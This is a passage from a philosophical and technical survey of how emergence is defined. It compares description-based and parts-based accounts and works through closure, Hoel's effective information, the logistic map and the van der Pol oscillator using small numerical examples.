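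Standish's example is the glider from the Game of Life. The microlanguage has terms for cells, their states and their neighbourhoods. To describe a glider in that language, we would have to give its pattern of live cells, but there is no single pattern, because a glider can be anywhere on the grid and face any of four directions. The microlanguage also has no way to express that a glider here and a glider one cell further along the diagonal are the same glider at different times. Standish concludes that a glider as a thing in itself belongs only to the macrodescription.

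He adds two conditions. The microdescription must not be at fault, so a simulation that follows it should still produce the phenomenon. The macrodescription must also be a good theory, one that predicts or explains what the system does. There is no general procedure for finding out whether a system has emergent properties, because someone has to come up with the macrodescription first.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a similar idea *conceptual emergence*. In *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2008), he distinguished it from *inferential* emergence, which concerns what people can derive, and *ontological* emergence, which concerns what exists. In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, he wrote that conceptual emergence occurs when people must represent a phenomenon differently to understand it or represent it effectively.

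His example there is a neural network that recognises images. At first nobody could interpret what the inner layers of such networks represented. Researchers then mapped the contents of each layer back onto pixels, and found that the first layer represented edges and the next combinations of edges. Humphreys thought that, although new concepts appear at each layer, there is less reason to call them emergent once we can see how each layer's representations combine those of the layer before. He left open whether the mapping had revealed the network's own representations or created them.

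The plainest statement of the description-based view is in Yohan John's blog post *What is emergence, and why should we care about it?* (2020). John wrote that emergence occurs when there is "a conceptual discontinuity between two descriptions targeting the same phenomenon". His examples include the flock and surface tension. Liquids have surface tension, but the term doesn't apply to a gas, which has no surface. When a gas condenses, it therefore acquires a property that its earlier description could not include. John says that a mismatch between descriptions of parts and descriptions of wholes is one common type of discontinuity, which implies that there are others.

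Hempel and Oppenheim, Steels, and Ronald and colleagues all mention components in their definitions, the last of these in their design condition. Henle, Cariani, Standish, Humphreys and John do not, but Standish's glider still consists of cells, and John's gas and liquid consist of molecules. Leaving parts out of a definition doesn't show that emergence occurs in anything without parts.

### Four ways to fail to translate

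"One description does not map onto the other" can mean at least four things:

- *A term has no definition in the other language.* Suppose we describe a telephone network using only "this phone has a line to that phone", "is the same phone as", "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Logicians have proved that no sentence in this language is true of all the networks in which any phone can reach any other, directly or through a chain, and false of all the rest. Roughly speaking, a sentence of a given length can only check for chains up to a certain length.
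- *A term has a definition, but only as an unusable list.* This is Fodor's complaint about money. Someone could in principle list every physical event that has ever counted as a payment, but a physicist would have no use for the list and it would not cover the next form of money.
- *The terms have definitions, but the laws do not follow.* Physicists can define the entropy of a gas by counting arrangements of its molecules. They cannot derive from the laws of motion alone that entropy never falls. For every motion in which it rises, the same laws allow the reverse motion, in which it falls. The derivation needs a further assumption, usually about how the gas started out.
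- *The laws follow, but the derivation is too long.* The rules for Langton's ant determine which cell it will occupy after a billion moves. Somebody who has no shortcut must work through a billion moves to find out.

An enormous derivation can separate two statements in the same language. The ant's position, for example, is already described in terms of cells and moves. Bedau's weak emergence concerns derivations this long, as does a definition by Vince Darley, which Ryan quotes, on which a phenomenon is truly emergent when simulation is the best way to predict it. Neither definition requires a second vocabulary, so it is misleading to count excessive length as a mismatch between descriptions, although people often do.

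Undefinable terms are also rarer than they look. If a system has finitely many states and its macro-description depends entirely on those states, we can always define a macro-term by listing the states it covers. For example, we can define "exactly two of the four birds face left" by listing six arrangements. In the telephone example, a list would work for a network of ten phones. The term is undefinable only because the definition must be a single sentence that works for networks of every size.

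Standish's glider has the same problem. A glider has four orientations and goes through four shapes in each, which makes sixteen patterns of live cells. On a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells whose edges join up, a list of all possible gliders has sixteen million entries. But if the microlanguage includes the phrase "somewhere on the grid", we can cut the list to sixteen. So the glider is a good example of an unusable list only if the microlanguage is very poor. Anyone who claims that a term does not translate has to specify which logical words the other language contains.

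Failed derivations seem to be the most robust of the four kinds. In the entropy case, more computing power or a richer vocabulary would not help, because the conclusion does not follow from the laws. Failed derivations are also the kind that Hempel and Oppenheim's definition covers. Chemists completed the derivation for sarcolactic acid by learning a law, but someone who knew every law of motion would still need a fact about the starting conditions to complete the one for the gas.

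### Vocabularies that merely differ

Defining emergence as a mismatch between two descriptions may be too broad, because almost any two vocabularies fail to match. A tax inspector describes a house by its tax band and a decorator describes it by the colours of its walls. Neither can translate the other's description, but nobody would say that the tax band emerges from the paint.

Hempel and Oppenheim saw a version of this problem in biology. Biology uses terms that physics and chemistry do not contain, so biological facts cannot be deduced from purely physical and chemical premises. They said that calling life emergent is trivial if it means only this. They proposed adding to the theory every known law that connects the two vocabularies before asking what can be deduced. Life is emergent in this less trivial sense if large classes of biological facts still have no explanation.

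That deals only with vocabularies that science has already connected. The dependence requirement rules out the tax band as a case of emergence, because two houses with identical paint can be in different tax bands.

Standish also requires the macrodescription to be a good theory, which rules out nonsense vocabularies. Suppose someone sorts the states of a gas into two enormous groups at random and calls them "blue" and "green". Whether the gas is blue depends entirely on its molecules, and "blue" could be defined only by an unusable list of states, yet nothing interesting has emerged. The vocabulary fails Standish's condition because knowing that the gas is blue now would not help anyone predict anything. He states this important condition only briefly and doesn't say exactly how good a theory has to be. He leaves that to accounts of how scientists develop theories, and doubts that there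 is a single best macrodescription for any system. The most exact versions of the condition use maps between state spaces.

We also can't rely on the boundaries between sciences to locate the interesting mismatches. In *Explaining Emergence*, Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (1997) reject the common view that emergence occurs at the borders between the large sciences, where one science can't explain something and another takes over. They point out that physics alone contains many cases, including crystal growth, phase transitions and fluid flow.

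### Whether emergence depends on the observer

If emergence is a relation between descriptions, and people make descriptions, it might seem that emergence is a fact about people. Bonabeau and Dessalles accepted this conclusion. They treat an observer as a set of detectors, which are devices that respond yes or no, together with tools for describing what the detectors pick up. Write C for the length of the shortest description of a system S using tools T and detectors D₁ to Dₖ. Something emerges when a further detector, Dₖ, becomes active and the description gets shorter:

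C(S | T, D₁, …, Dₖ) < C(S | T, D₁, …, Dₖ₋₁)

where the left side applies after Dₖ becomes active and the right side before. For instance, once a listener has recognised a word, there is no need to list the sounds in it as well. Bonabeau and Dessalles infer that emergence is not in the system and that nothing would emerge without human observers and their concepts.

Critics see this as reason enough to drop the idea of emergence. In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, the philosopher John Heil argues that its proponents mistake gaps in our explanations for gaps in reality.

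Standish's reply is that a thing can be relative to a description without being subjective, and he gives entropy as an example. Its formula is

S = k · ln W

where k is a constant and W is the number of microstates that fit a given macrostate. W depends on which descriptions we choose. With the four birds on a wire, if the macro-description is the number facing left, then W is 6 when the number is two and 1 when the number is zero. Someone who prefers a different macro-description will get different values. But two people who choose the same pair of descriptions must agree, however much or little they know and whatever they feel about birds. Similarly, "Leeds is north" is incomplete, and "Leeds is north of London" is a plain fact.

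This reply seems right, but it doesn't work for every definition. It works for Standish's own once we have specified the two languages. It also works for Hempel and Oppenheim's, since whether a conclusion follows from a given theory is a matter of logic. Their definition depends on what people know only because they recommend using the theories available at the time. The reply even works for Bonabeau and Dessalles's definition, because they allow the "observer" to be a computational device or a grammar. Their formula can then hold with no human present, so their remark that nothing would emerge without us goes further than their definition. The reply does not work for definitions based on surprise, because surprise is a state of a particular person and can wear off.

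Heil's charge has some force against emergence that consists only in a missing law, as with sarcolactic acid before chemists knew why it rotated light. It has less force against the gas, because the gap between the laws of motion and rising entropy doesn't come from ignorance of the laws. John takes a middle position, holding that two scientific descriptions of the same phenomenon are a good place to look for emergence and that this doesn't make emergence purely subjective. He also concedes that a determined reductionist can always take a discontinuity to mean that the right theory is still missing or is too hard to compute with.

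### Resolution and scope

Ryan's argument is more damaging because it grants that both descriptions are good. He says descriptions can differ in *resolution*, which is how fine their distinctions are, and in *scope*, which is the set of components and the stretch of time they cover. He calls a property emergent if it is present in the macrostate and absent from the microstate, and asks which of these two differences could produce such a property.

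Suppose the two descriptions have the same scope and differ only in resolution. The macrostate is then a coarse-graining of the microstate. Anyone who has the microstate can apply the coarse-graining and check the result for the property, so if the property is present in the macrostate, it was already present in the microstate. The right coarse-graining may be very hard to find, but it reveals structure that was hidden, not new structure. Ryan calls such properties weakly emergent and thinks they reflect a limitation of the observer.

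A change of scope is different. Ryan's first example is a Möbius strip built from a ring of triangles. The strip is a band with a half-twist and has only one side, but removing any triangle leaves a piece with two sides. Looking at a smaller piece more closely would not reveal the one-sidedness, because the piece doesn't have it.

His second example is a method for sharing a secret. A small version uses the remainders left after dividing by 11. Suppose the secret is 7 and the person sharing it picks the random number 5. The first piece is 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves 1. The second is 7 + 5 + 5 = 17, which leaves 6. Someone with both pieces doubles the first and subtracts the second to get −4, then adds 11 to get 7. Someone with only the first piece learns nothing about the secret, since every possible secret from 0 to 10 fits that piece with exactly one choice of random number. Only the two pieces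 together give any information about the secret, much like the bit of synergy in the two coins.

Ryan's argument does establish that a change of resolution can't add anything the details don't already determine. Most supporters of a description-based definition would agree. Standish, for example, requires a simulation of the microdescription to reproduce the phenomenon, which would be impossible if the details did not determine it. These supporters disagree with Ryan about what it takes for a property to be *present* in a description.

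A medical scanner illustrates the two answers. Humphreys mentions that such a machine first records a *sinogram*, an image few people can interpret, which a known mathematical operation turns into a recognisable picture of the body. On Ryan's view, the picture is present in the sinogram because we can compute one from the other. On Humphreys's terms, it is present only implicitly. If implicit presence counts as presence, as it does for Ryan, every property that the microstate determines is already there, and two descriptions with the same scope can never yield emergence. If we require explicit presence, the glider is emergent, but so is the picture until someone applies the operation. Humphreys avoids that result by saying, in reply to a reader, that representations are not candidates for emergence when people largely understand how to transform them back. But this reply makes emergence depend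 again on what observers understand. Standish's version has less trouble here because it depends on which concepts are basic in each language, and that doesn't change when someone learns to translate.

Ryan's alternative has a drawback too. The Möbius strip and a piece of it are different objects, not two descriptions of one system. Comparing them is closer to comparing a whole with its parts, and Ryan does define spatial scope as a set of components. But scope also extends in time. His third example is a process that repeats every P steps, such as a single lamp that runs through a fixed sequence of colours. The repetition becomes detectable only once the record covers P + 1 successive moments, so the scope has to include more moments but doesn't need more lamps.

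## Definitions that use only states and a map between them

Standish requires the macro-description to be a good theory, and several researchers have tried to make this condition more precise. They start from a state space, a rule for how states follow one another, and a map that sorts the states into groups. A very small system is enough to compare their proposals.

The system has three states, A, B and C, and it moves once per time step with these probabilities:

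| Now | Next A | Next B | Next C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table could describe a lamp that either flickers at random between two shades of red or stays green. The same table could also describe something with a million parts.

### Which groupings are closed

A grouping is closed if someone who knows only the current group can predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, write this condition as

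Φ(K · x) = K′ · Φ(x)

where x gives the probability of each detailed state, K is the rule for detailed states, Φ is the map that groups them, and K′ is a rule for the groups. Moving the system and then grouping must give the same result as grouping and then moving.

Suppose we group A with B. Then

P(next in AB | now A) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

P(next in AB | now B) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

P(next in C | now C) = 1

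It makes no difference whether the system is in A or B, so the grouped description has a rule of its own: AB stays AB, and C stays C. Now suppose we group A with C instead:

P(next in AC | now A) = 1/2 + 0 = 1/2

P(next in AC | now C) = 0 + 1 = 1

There is no single probability that AC is followed by AC, because the answer depends on the distinction that the grouping removed. The best compromise is 3/4, which is off by 1/4 for each state. Liu and Zhang call the largest such error the *closure defect*. It is 0 for the first grouping and 1/4 for the second, and researchers can decide how large a defect they will tolerate.

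The closure condition requires states, probabilities and a map, but not components, unless the states themselves count as components.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal of closure with a line of code, c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing. The program follows its own rules even though it needs hardware to run.

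But closure is too easy to achieve. If we put all three states in one group, the system always stays in that group, so the grouping is closed but uninformative. Pure noise causes a similar problem. If every state led to A, B or C with probability 1/3, every grouping would be closed. For example, AC would follow with probability 2/3 whatever came before. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, objects more generally that closure only identifies valid compressions of a system. In his view, emergence also requires the macro-description to add something.

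### Effective information

In 2013 Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed a measure of what it adds. Imagine an experimenter who sets the system to each of its states equally often and records what happens next. *Effective information* (EI) is the average amount by which knowing the chosen state changes the forecast. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives the formula

EI = (1/n) · Σ D(next state, given s ‖ E)

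where n is the number of states, s runs over all of them, E is the average forecast, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another.

In the three-state description, the average forecast is 1/3 for each state. The calculation is

A: log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585

B: log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585

C: log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585

EI = (0.585 + 0.585 + 1.585) / 3 ≈ 0.918 bits

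With A and B grouped, the average forecast is 1/2 for each of the two groups, and each group always leads to itself. Each therefore contributes log₂ 2 = 1, and EI is 1 bit. The coarser description has the higher EI, which Hoel calls *causal emergence*.

| Grouping | Closed? | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C all separate | Yes | 0.918 bits |
| AB, C | Yes | 1 bit |
| AC, B | No | 0.049 bits |
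| BC, A | No | 0.049 bits |
| ABC | Yes | 0 bits |

Hoel shows that EI is the product of *size* (log₂ n for n states) and *effectiveness*, which is highest when each state leads reliably to a next state that no other state leads to. Grouping A with B reduces the size from 1.585 to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.579 to 1. Grouping raises EI more in larger versions of the system. If seven states mix evenly and an eighth stays put, the detailed description has just over half a bit of EI. That figure falls towards zero as more states join the mix, while the two-group description always has 1 bit.

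The formula uses only the table of probabilities. Some of Hoel's examples are circuits of logic gates, where the table has to be worked out from the components, but he also allows systems "defined only as state transitions".

A closed grouping needn't have higher EI. If A always led to B and B always led to A, grouping them would still be closed, but EI would fall from 1.585 bits to 1 bit. In general, grouping cannot raise EI when the detailed rule is deterministic and no two states lead to the same one. Hoel accepts this and replies that few causal models in science are like that. Even so, EI could never reveal emergence in a system whose full microscopic description was deterministic and reversible.

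### Where the extra information comes from

It's strange that a description could gain information by leaving something out. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) acknowledges, when discussing this theory, that compression never produces an overall gain.

Eberhardt and Lee offered a diagnosis in *Causal Emergence* (2022). Hoel's experimenter chooses each state of a description equally often, but choosing the groups equally often usually means choosing the detailed states unequally. With three states, the experimenter chooses A, B and C a third of the time each. With the two groups AB and C, the experimenter chooses each group half the time, and so chooses A and B a quarter of the time each.

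We can see how much this matters by keeping the experimenter's choices fixed and changing only the description:

| How often the experimenter chooses A, B, C | Information, three states | Information, AB and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions tie in both rows. So the whole gain of 0.082 bits comes from switching rows between one calculation and the other.

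Eberhardt and Lee have two further objections. First, Hoel's method can group states with quite different effects, which makes it ambiguous what an intervention on the group is. They compare this to setting someone's total cholesterol without specifying how much of each kind, when the kinds affect the heart differently. Setting our system to AC is ambiguous in the same way. Second, finding the best grouping and then running it for two steps can give a different result from running the detailed system for two steps and then finding the best grouping. Neither problem arises for AB and C, because A and B have identical effects, but the objection about the experimenter's choices still applies even there.

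Hoel defends letting the choices differ between descriptions. If they couldn't, he argues, anyone measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight "on" and "off" by the number of atomic arrangements that count as each. That's a good reason to choose on and off equally often when studying switches, but a weaker one for saying that the macro description beats the micro description, because that comparison should change one thing at a time.

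Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from several fields and found cases of causal emergence with all of them. They also showed that the measures are built from a small set of shared quantities, so agreement among the measures is weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be.

### Hoel's revision

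The 2025 version of the theory drops the size term, partly because EI does not increase under some groupings that seem natural. Suppose we add a state D to our system, so that C and D mix evenly as A and B do. Grouping the states into AB and CD seems at least as sensible as the earlier grouping, but EI is 1 bit with or without it. Hoel gives an eight-state version of this example.

The new measure adds two quantities and subtracts 1:

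- *Determinism* is 1 minus the average uncertainty about the next state, divided by log₂ n.
- *Specificity* is the uncertainty in the average forecast, also divided by log₂ n. It is high when different states lead to different places.

In the three-state description, determinism is 1 − 0.667/1.585 ≈ 0.579 and specificity is 1, so the total is 0.579. Grouping A and B raises determinism to 1 and leaves specificity at 1, so the total rises by about 0.42 to 1. Hoel now says that the detailed description and the macro-description each contribute a share, whereas he previously said that the macro-description replaces the detailed one. In larger systems, several intermediate groupings may also contribute. He discards any grouping whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed description.

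Hoel claims that the gain no longer depends on switching the experimenter's choices, and in our example he is right. If the experimenter chooses A, B and C a third of the time each under both descriptions, the totals are 0.579 and 0.918. But the new measure is the information from the earlier table divided by log₂ n. The information is 0.918 bits under both descriptions, so the total rises only because log₂ n falls from 1.585 to 1. The coarser description makes fuller use of a smaller range of states, and it's debatable whether that amounts to extra causation.

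Hoel also offers a version without logarithms, based on *sufficiency* (how probable the effect is, given the cause) and *necessity* (1 minus how probable the effect would be without that cause). Grouping A with B raises average sufficiency from 2/3 to 1 and average necessity from 5/6 to 1. This gain comes from asking an easier question, not from dividing by a smaller number, since it's easier to predict that the next state will be A or B than to predict which. Hoel would say the easier question is often the right one. For example, an incoming signal can't guarantee any exact movement of ions in a neuron, but it may well guarantee that the neuron fires.

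Another measure, developed by Zhang and others, doesn't need a map. As Liu and Zhang describe it, the measure treats the table of probabilities as a matrix and computes its singular values, which show how much of the difference between starting points survives one step. For our system they are 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 2/3. Dropping the zero raises it to 1, and the measure counts this increase of 1/3 as emergence. The two remaining values correspond to the two groups, although nobody specified a grouping. A separate procedure can use the same calculation to construct a grouping.

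### Prediction per bit of memory

The statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed a definition that asks how well a description uses its memory. According to Shalizi, in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other and can be predicted more efficiently. Liu and Zhang give a formula for this kind of efficiency:

efficiency = I(R; future) / H(R)

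where R is whatever the description remembers about the system, H(R) is how many bits it takes to remember it, and I(R; future) is how many bits it provides about what comes next.

Suppose our system is equally likely to be in A, B or C. Remembering the exact state takes 1.585 bits, but it only lets us predict whether the system will stay in AB or in C, which is 0.918 bits of information about the future. The efficiency is therefore 0.918/1.585, or about 0.579. Remembering only the group takes 0.918 bits and gives the same 0.918 bits about the future, so the efficiency is 1. By this measure, AB and C are emergent.

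But the comparison is a little unfair to the detailed description, because its memory includes useless information. Predicting the exact next state doesn't require knowing whether the last one was A or B. If we drop that distinction, the detailed description also needs only 0.918 bits of memory, its efficiency is also 1, and the gain disappears. Liu and Zhang note that efficiency rises only if the original memory contained redundant information. So whether our example counts as emergent depends on whether we remove the redundant information from the detailed description before making the comparison.

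Shalizi reports proving that, for a simple ideal gas, thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics in this sense. The formula has no term for the gas's molecules.

He also argues briefly that the philosophers' notion of supervenience adds nothing to the first half of his definition. If two systems can't differ at the higher level without differing at the lower level, then each lower-level state goes with exactly one higher-level state, so the higher-level state is a function of the lower-level one. A definition that doesn't mention parts can therefore meet the requirement that the higher level depend on the lower, because the map supplies that dependence. Philosophers often also require the connection to hold by necessity, which the existence of a function doesn't establish by itself.

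### Processes that predict themselves

The remaining proposals allow the macro-description to use its whole past, not just its present state. Barnett and Seth call a macro-process *dynamically independent* if the detailed past adds nothing to what the macro-process's own past says about its next state:

I(next Y; past of X | past of Y) = 0

where X is the detailed process and Y is a function of it. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested searching for good macro-variables by making a similar quantity as small as possible.

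For AB and C, the quantity is zero. For AC and B, if the three states are again equally likely and the record of groups covers only the present moment, knowing the exact state adds about 0.21 bits. With a record of two steps it adds 0.16 bits, and with ten steps only 0.003. A system that moves between A and B will soon turn up in B, so a long unbroken run of AC means that the system is almost certainly in C. With an endless record, knowing the exact state adds nothing, because an observer who can see only AC and B can use memory to work out whether the system is in AB or C.

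AC and B therefore fail the step-by-step test of closure but pass a test that allows unlimited memory. They would also pass if the system always started in C, because then there would be nothing to predict. Hoel's related objection to measures of this kind is that they depend on how varied the observed behaviour happens to be.

Rosas and colleagues go further and ask what a process computes. Their method is to sort pasts into *causal states*, putting two pasts together if they lead to the same forecast. For any macro-process, we can do this sorting twice, once with the detailed pasts and once with the macro-process's own pasts. They distinguish three kinds of closure:

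- *Informational closure*: the macro-process's own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does.
- *Causal closure*: the two sortings match, so the macro-process keeps track of every distinction that matters for its future.
- *Computational closure*: the causal states of the macro-process are themselves a coarse-graining of the causal states of the detailed process.

For AB and C, both sortings give the same two causal states. For AC and B, the detailed pasts also give two, depending on whether the last state was C. But if the record began at a definite moment, the process's own pasts give infinitely many. One covers every past that contains a B, and each possible length of an unbroken run of AC has its own, because the forecast changes slightly with the length. An observer with this coarser view would need a more complicated machine than an observer who could see everything.

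All three kinds of closure, like dynamical independence, need only a process and a function of it. By contrast, under the definition that Rosas, Mediano and colleagues published in 2020, a system must have at least two parts to show emergence, though two coins can be enough.

### Maps that succeed and maps that fail

In all these proposals, a map that works counts toward emergence, as it does in Rizi's requirement that the macro-description remain predictive. But on a description-based definition, a phenomenon is emergent when one description does *not* translate into the other. The two kinds of definition seem to contradict each other if they define the same thing.

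Mapping states is different from translating terms. In the telephone example, the list of lines determines whether every phone can reach every other, so there is a function from the detailed state to the answer, even though no single sentence about lines defines the term. Fodor's example of money has the same structure if the physical facts determine which events are payments. Rizi likewise maps molecular speeds to temperature, but still says that thermodynamics and classical mechanics have different concepts and ontologies.

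De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, turns this combination into a definition. He separates a *bare theory*, which is just the mathematics, from its *interpretation*, which says what in the world the mathematics is about. Emergence requires a link from the bottom theory to the top one that is many-to-one and reaches every part of the top theory. This map has to succeed. For what he calls ontological emergence, the interpretations must also fail to match:

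i(top) ∘ link ≠ i(bottom)

Here i(top) and i(bottom) are the interpretations of the two theories. Applying the link to the bottom theory and then interpreting the output gives a different result from interpreting the bottom theory directly. The top theory must also refer to something that the bottom theory does not.

One of De Haro's examples is masslessness in relativistic mechanics, where the link is a mathematical limit. An observer could in principle travel alongside any particle with mass, however small, so that it seemed to be at rest, but no observer could do this with a massless particle. We can take the limit as the mass goes to zero without trouble, but the resulting theory describes something that none of the others did. The example doesn't involve assembling parts, and De Haro objects to Wimsatt's definition because it can't cover such cases. However, a light particle and a massless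 one are different systems, so the example isn't quite a case of two descriptions of one system.

His other example, water, does involve a single system, but it's less convincing. He points out that the molecular theory can explain boiling, whereas hydrodynamics covers only the liquid. So the bottom theory covers something the top theory doesn't, but his condition requires the reverse.

For De Haro, merely dropping detail is never ontological emergence, because the bottom theory already refers to everything the top theory refers to. Our three-state system is an example. "AB" means "A or B", and the rule for AB follows from the rule for A and B in one line of arithmetic. So the system counts as emergent according to Hoel's measures, and on one reading of Shalizi's, but not on a description-based definition, which requires both a successful map and something that can't be translated.

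Failure is not enough by itself for emergence. In one sense every coarse-graining fails, because nobody can recover the lost detail from it, and if that counted, even the weathervane would be a case of emergence. The grouping of A with C fails more seriously, since it has no step-by-step rule of its own, but that only makes it a bad description, and nobody would call AC emergent because of it.

Liu and Zhang have a different argument against the definition, used by some mathematicians, of emergence as a failure to combine observations of separate parts into an observation of the whole. They object that a cascading failure, such as one power station's collapse overloading the next, would satisfy this definition even though it is harmful. This isn't persuasive, because harmful things can be emergent, and traffic jams are a standard example. The objection works only if emergence has to be an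 improvement, as it does on Liu and Zhang's own definition, which requires some chosen attribute to get better under a permitted and non-trivial coarse-graining. In one of their examples, grouping a network's 450 nodes into nine communities makes it more cohesive, and in another the same reduction makes it less cohesive. But they leave the choice of attribute to each field, and if a field chose brevity, almost every coarse-graining would qualify.

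A better reason why failure isn't enough is that emergence also requires dependence, the condition that ruled out the tax band, so something has to map one description to the other. Someone who thinks of dependence as causation might instead accept a map from earlier detailed states to later macro-states, but the definition would still need a map. It therefore has to specify both what succeeds and what fails. The detailed states must fix the macro-states, the macro-description must predict well enough to be useful, and some of its terms, laws or explanations must not be recoverable from the detailed description.

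## Cases with a single component

None of those three conditions refers to parts, so a description-based definition should cover any emergence in a system with only one component. Clear test cases are rare. Even the path of Langton's ant, which appears to be a single component, depends on all the cells it repaints. The simplest systems to test are equations in which only one quantity changes.

### The logistic map

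The *logistic map* is a rule for getting from one number to the next:

x → r · x · (1 − x)

Ecologists use it as a rough model of animals that breed once a year. Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, r is a fixed setting for how fast a small population grows, and the factor (1 − x) represents crowding. Starting from x = 0.5, two settings of r give quite different results:

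| r | Next five values | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.700, 0.588, 0.678, 0.611, 0.666 | Settles at about 0.643 |
| 3.2 | 0.800, 0.512, 0.800, 0.513, 0.799 | Alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799 |

A resting value x* has to satisfy x* = r · x* · (1 − x*), so apart from zero the only one is x* = 1 − 1/r. That is 0.643 when r is 2.8 and 0.6875 when r is 3.2. So the second map has a resting value too, but doesn't settle there. The reason is the slope of the rule at that point, which gives the factor by which a small error grows or shrinks at each step:

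slope = r · (1 − 2x*) = r − 2r + 2 = 2 − r

In the logistic map at r = 2.8, the slope at the resting value is −0.8. A value 0.01 too high is followed by one about 0.008 too low, then one about 0.0064 too high, and the error dies out. At r = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so the same error grows to about 0.012, then 0.0144, and the map moves away from its resting value. The change happens at r = 3, where the slope is −1, and this can be calculated without running the map.

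Applying the rule twice and looking for values that return to themselves gives the alternating pair:

x = [r + 1 ± √((r + 1)(r − 3))] / (2r)

Below r = 3 this requires the square root of a negative number, so there is no pair. Above r = 3, we can call values greater than x* the "high phase" and values less than x* the "low phase". If two copies of the map at r = 3.2 start from 0.6 and 0.7, they stay out of step forever, and we can say which phase each is in. At r = 2.8 both copies end up at 0.643, and we can no longer assign them phases.

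Testing for closure does not reveal this change. At r = 2.8 the map also alternates above and below its resting value of 0.643 as it approaches it, so after the first few steps "high" predicts "low" and "low" predicts "high" at both settings. But the gap between the high and low values shrinks toward zero at 2.8, while it lasts at 3.2.

On a parts-based definition, the alternation is not emergent, because a single number has no components. The parts would have to be the animals, which the equation doesn't represent. On a description-based definition, the answer depends on how strict the definition is. The alternation is emergent by Standish's definition, because "phase" predicts well and is not a basic term of the rule. It is not emergent if some term, law or explanation has to be unrecoverable from the detailed description, because "high" just means "greater than 1 − 1/r" and the alternation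 follows from a few lines of algebra.

The map shows that a new description can become useful at a point that can be calculated exactly in advance, so novelty doesn't require unpredictability. De Haro likewise defines emergence as novelty rather than as a failure of deduction. He points out that Broad, who defined it as a failure of deduction, admitted that he had no conclusive example.

### Novelty at a threshold

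The philosopher Alexander Rueger turned changes like the one at r = 3 into a general account of emergence. Rueger (2000), in *Physical Emergence, Diachronic and Synchronic*, takes most of his illustrations from the van der Pol oscillator:

x″ − η(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0

Here x might be the strength of the oscillation in a circuit containing a triode, an early electronic valve. x′ is how fast x changes, x″ is how fast x′ changes, and η is a setting called the damping. The middle term adds energy when x is between −1 and 1 and removes it otherwise. One of the equation's early uses was to model the heartbeat.

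With η at zero, an oscillation keeps whatever size it starts with. With η slightly above zero, every oscillation ends up the same size. For an oscillation of size a, the average gain in energy is

η · (a²/2 − a⁴/8)

which is positive when a is below 2 and negative when a is above 2. An oscillation of size 1 therefore grows to about 2, and one of size 3 shrinks to about 2. This common rhythm is a *limit cycle*.

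Rueger calls a system's property novel if it meets two conditions. Systems that differ from this one only in the setting must lack the property, and a plot of position against velocity must show a pattern that smooth stretching could not produce from the old one. The limit cycle meets both conditions when η rises from zero. Raising η slightly from 0.5 changes only the timing of an existing cycle, so Rueger counts the result as a resultant, like an object's mass going from 9 kilograms to 10.

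He adds a test, under which the new behaviour reduces to the old if the two solutions stay close for all time when the setting is close enough to its old value. Relativistic momentum passes a similar test. At 1 percent of the speed of light it differs from Newton's value by about 0.005 percent, and at lower speeds by less. The oscillator fails. If η is tiny and the oscillation starts at size 1, the damped and undamped versions agree for many swings, but eventually the damped one reaches size 2 while the undamped one stays at size 1. A smaller η only delays this. Mathematicians call such a limit *singular*.

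Rueger says that a singular limit always brings a new pattern, and from then on he treats his tests for novelty and irreducibility as one. But the logistic map's alternation between two values is novel by his definition and also reducible by it. The alternation is a new pattern, yet at r = 3.0001 the two values differ by less than 0.007, however long the map runs, and they get closer as r approaches 3.

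The parts of the triode circuit would be the resistor, the valve and so on. These interact, and replacing one with a slightly different version can change η, so the limit cycle can count as emergent under a parts-based definition. Rueger still calls emergent properties structural, meaning they depend on how a system's parts are arranged, and he doesn't claim to do without parts. But he thinks philosophers' focus on micro and macro levels is a prejudice, and his tests use only a setting and a pattern of motion.

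Rueger's tests also don't quite fit a description-based definition. They compare a damped oscillator with an undamped one, which are either two systems or one system at two times. In a second version, he compares the full system with its undamped core, treated as a sub-system at the same moment. But the core alone describes the damped oscillator wrongly in the long run, and a mismatch between a right description and a wrong one is weaker evidence of emergence than a mismatch between two good ones.

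*Emergence as a Construct* similarly associates emergence with the appearance of new *attractors*, the patterns that a system settles into. In chaotic systems, tiny differences grow quickly, and the attractors are often infinitely detailed, in which case they are called strange attractors. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. Newman (1996), in *Emergence and Strange Attractors*, made the bolder claim that being in the basin of a strange attractor is an emergent property of any chaotic system, and argued that this makes room for accounts of the mind that don't reduce it to physics. According to Goldstein, who writes about complexity, Newman claims that nobody can deduce or predict this property from earlier conditions, or reduce it to them.

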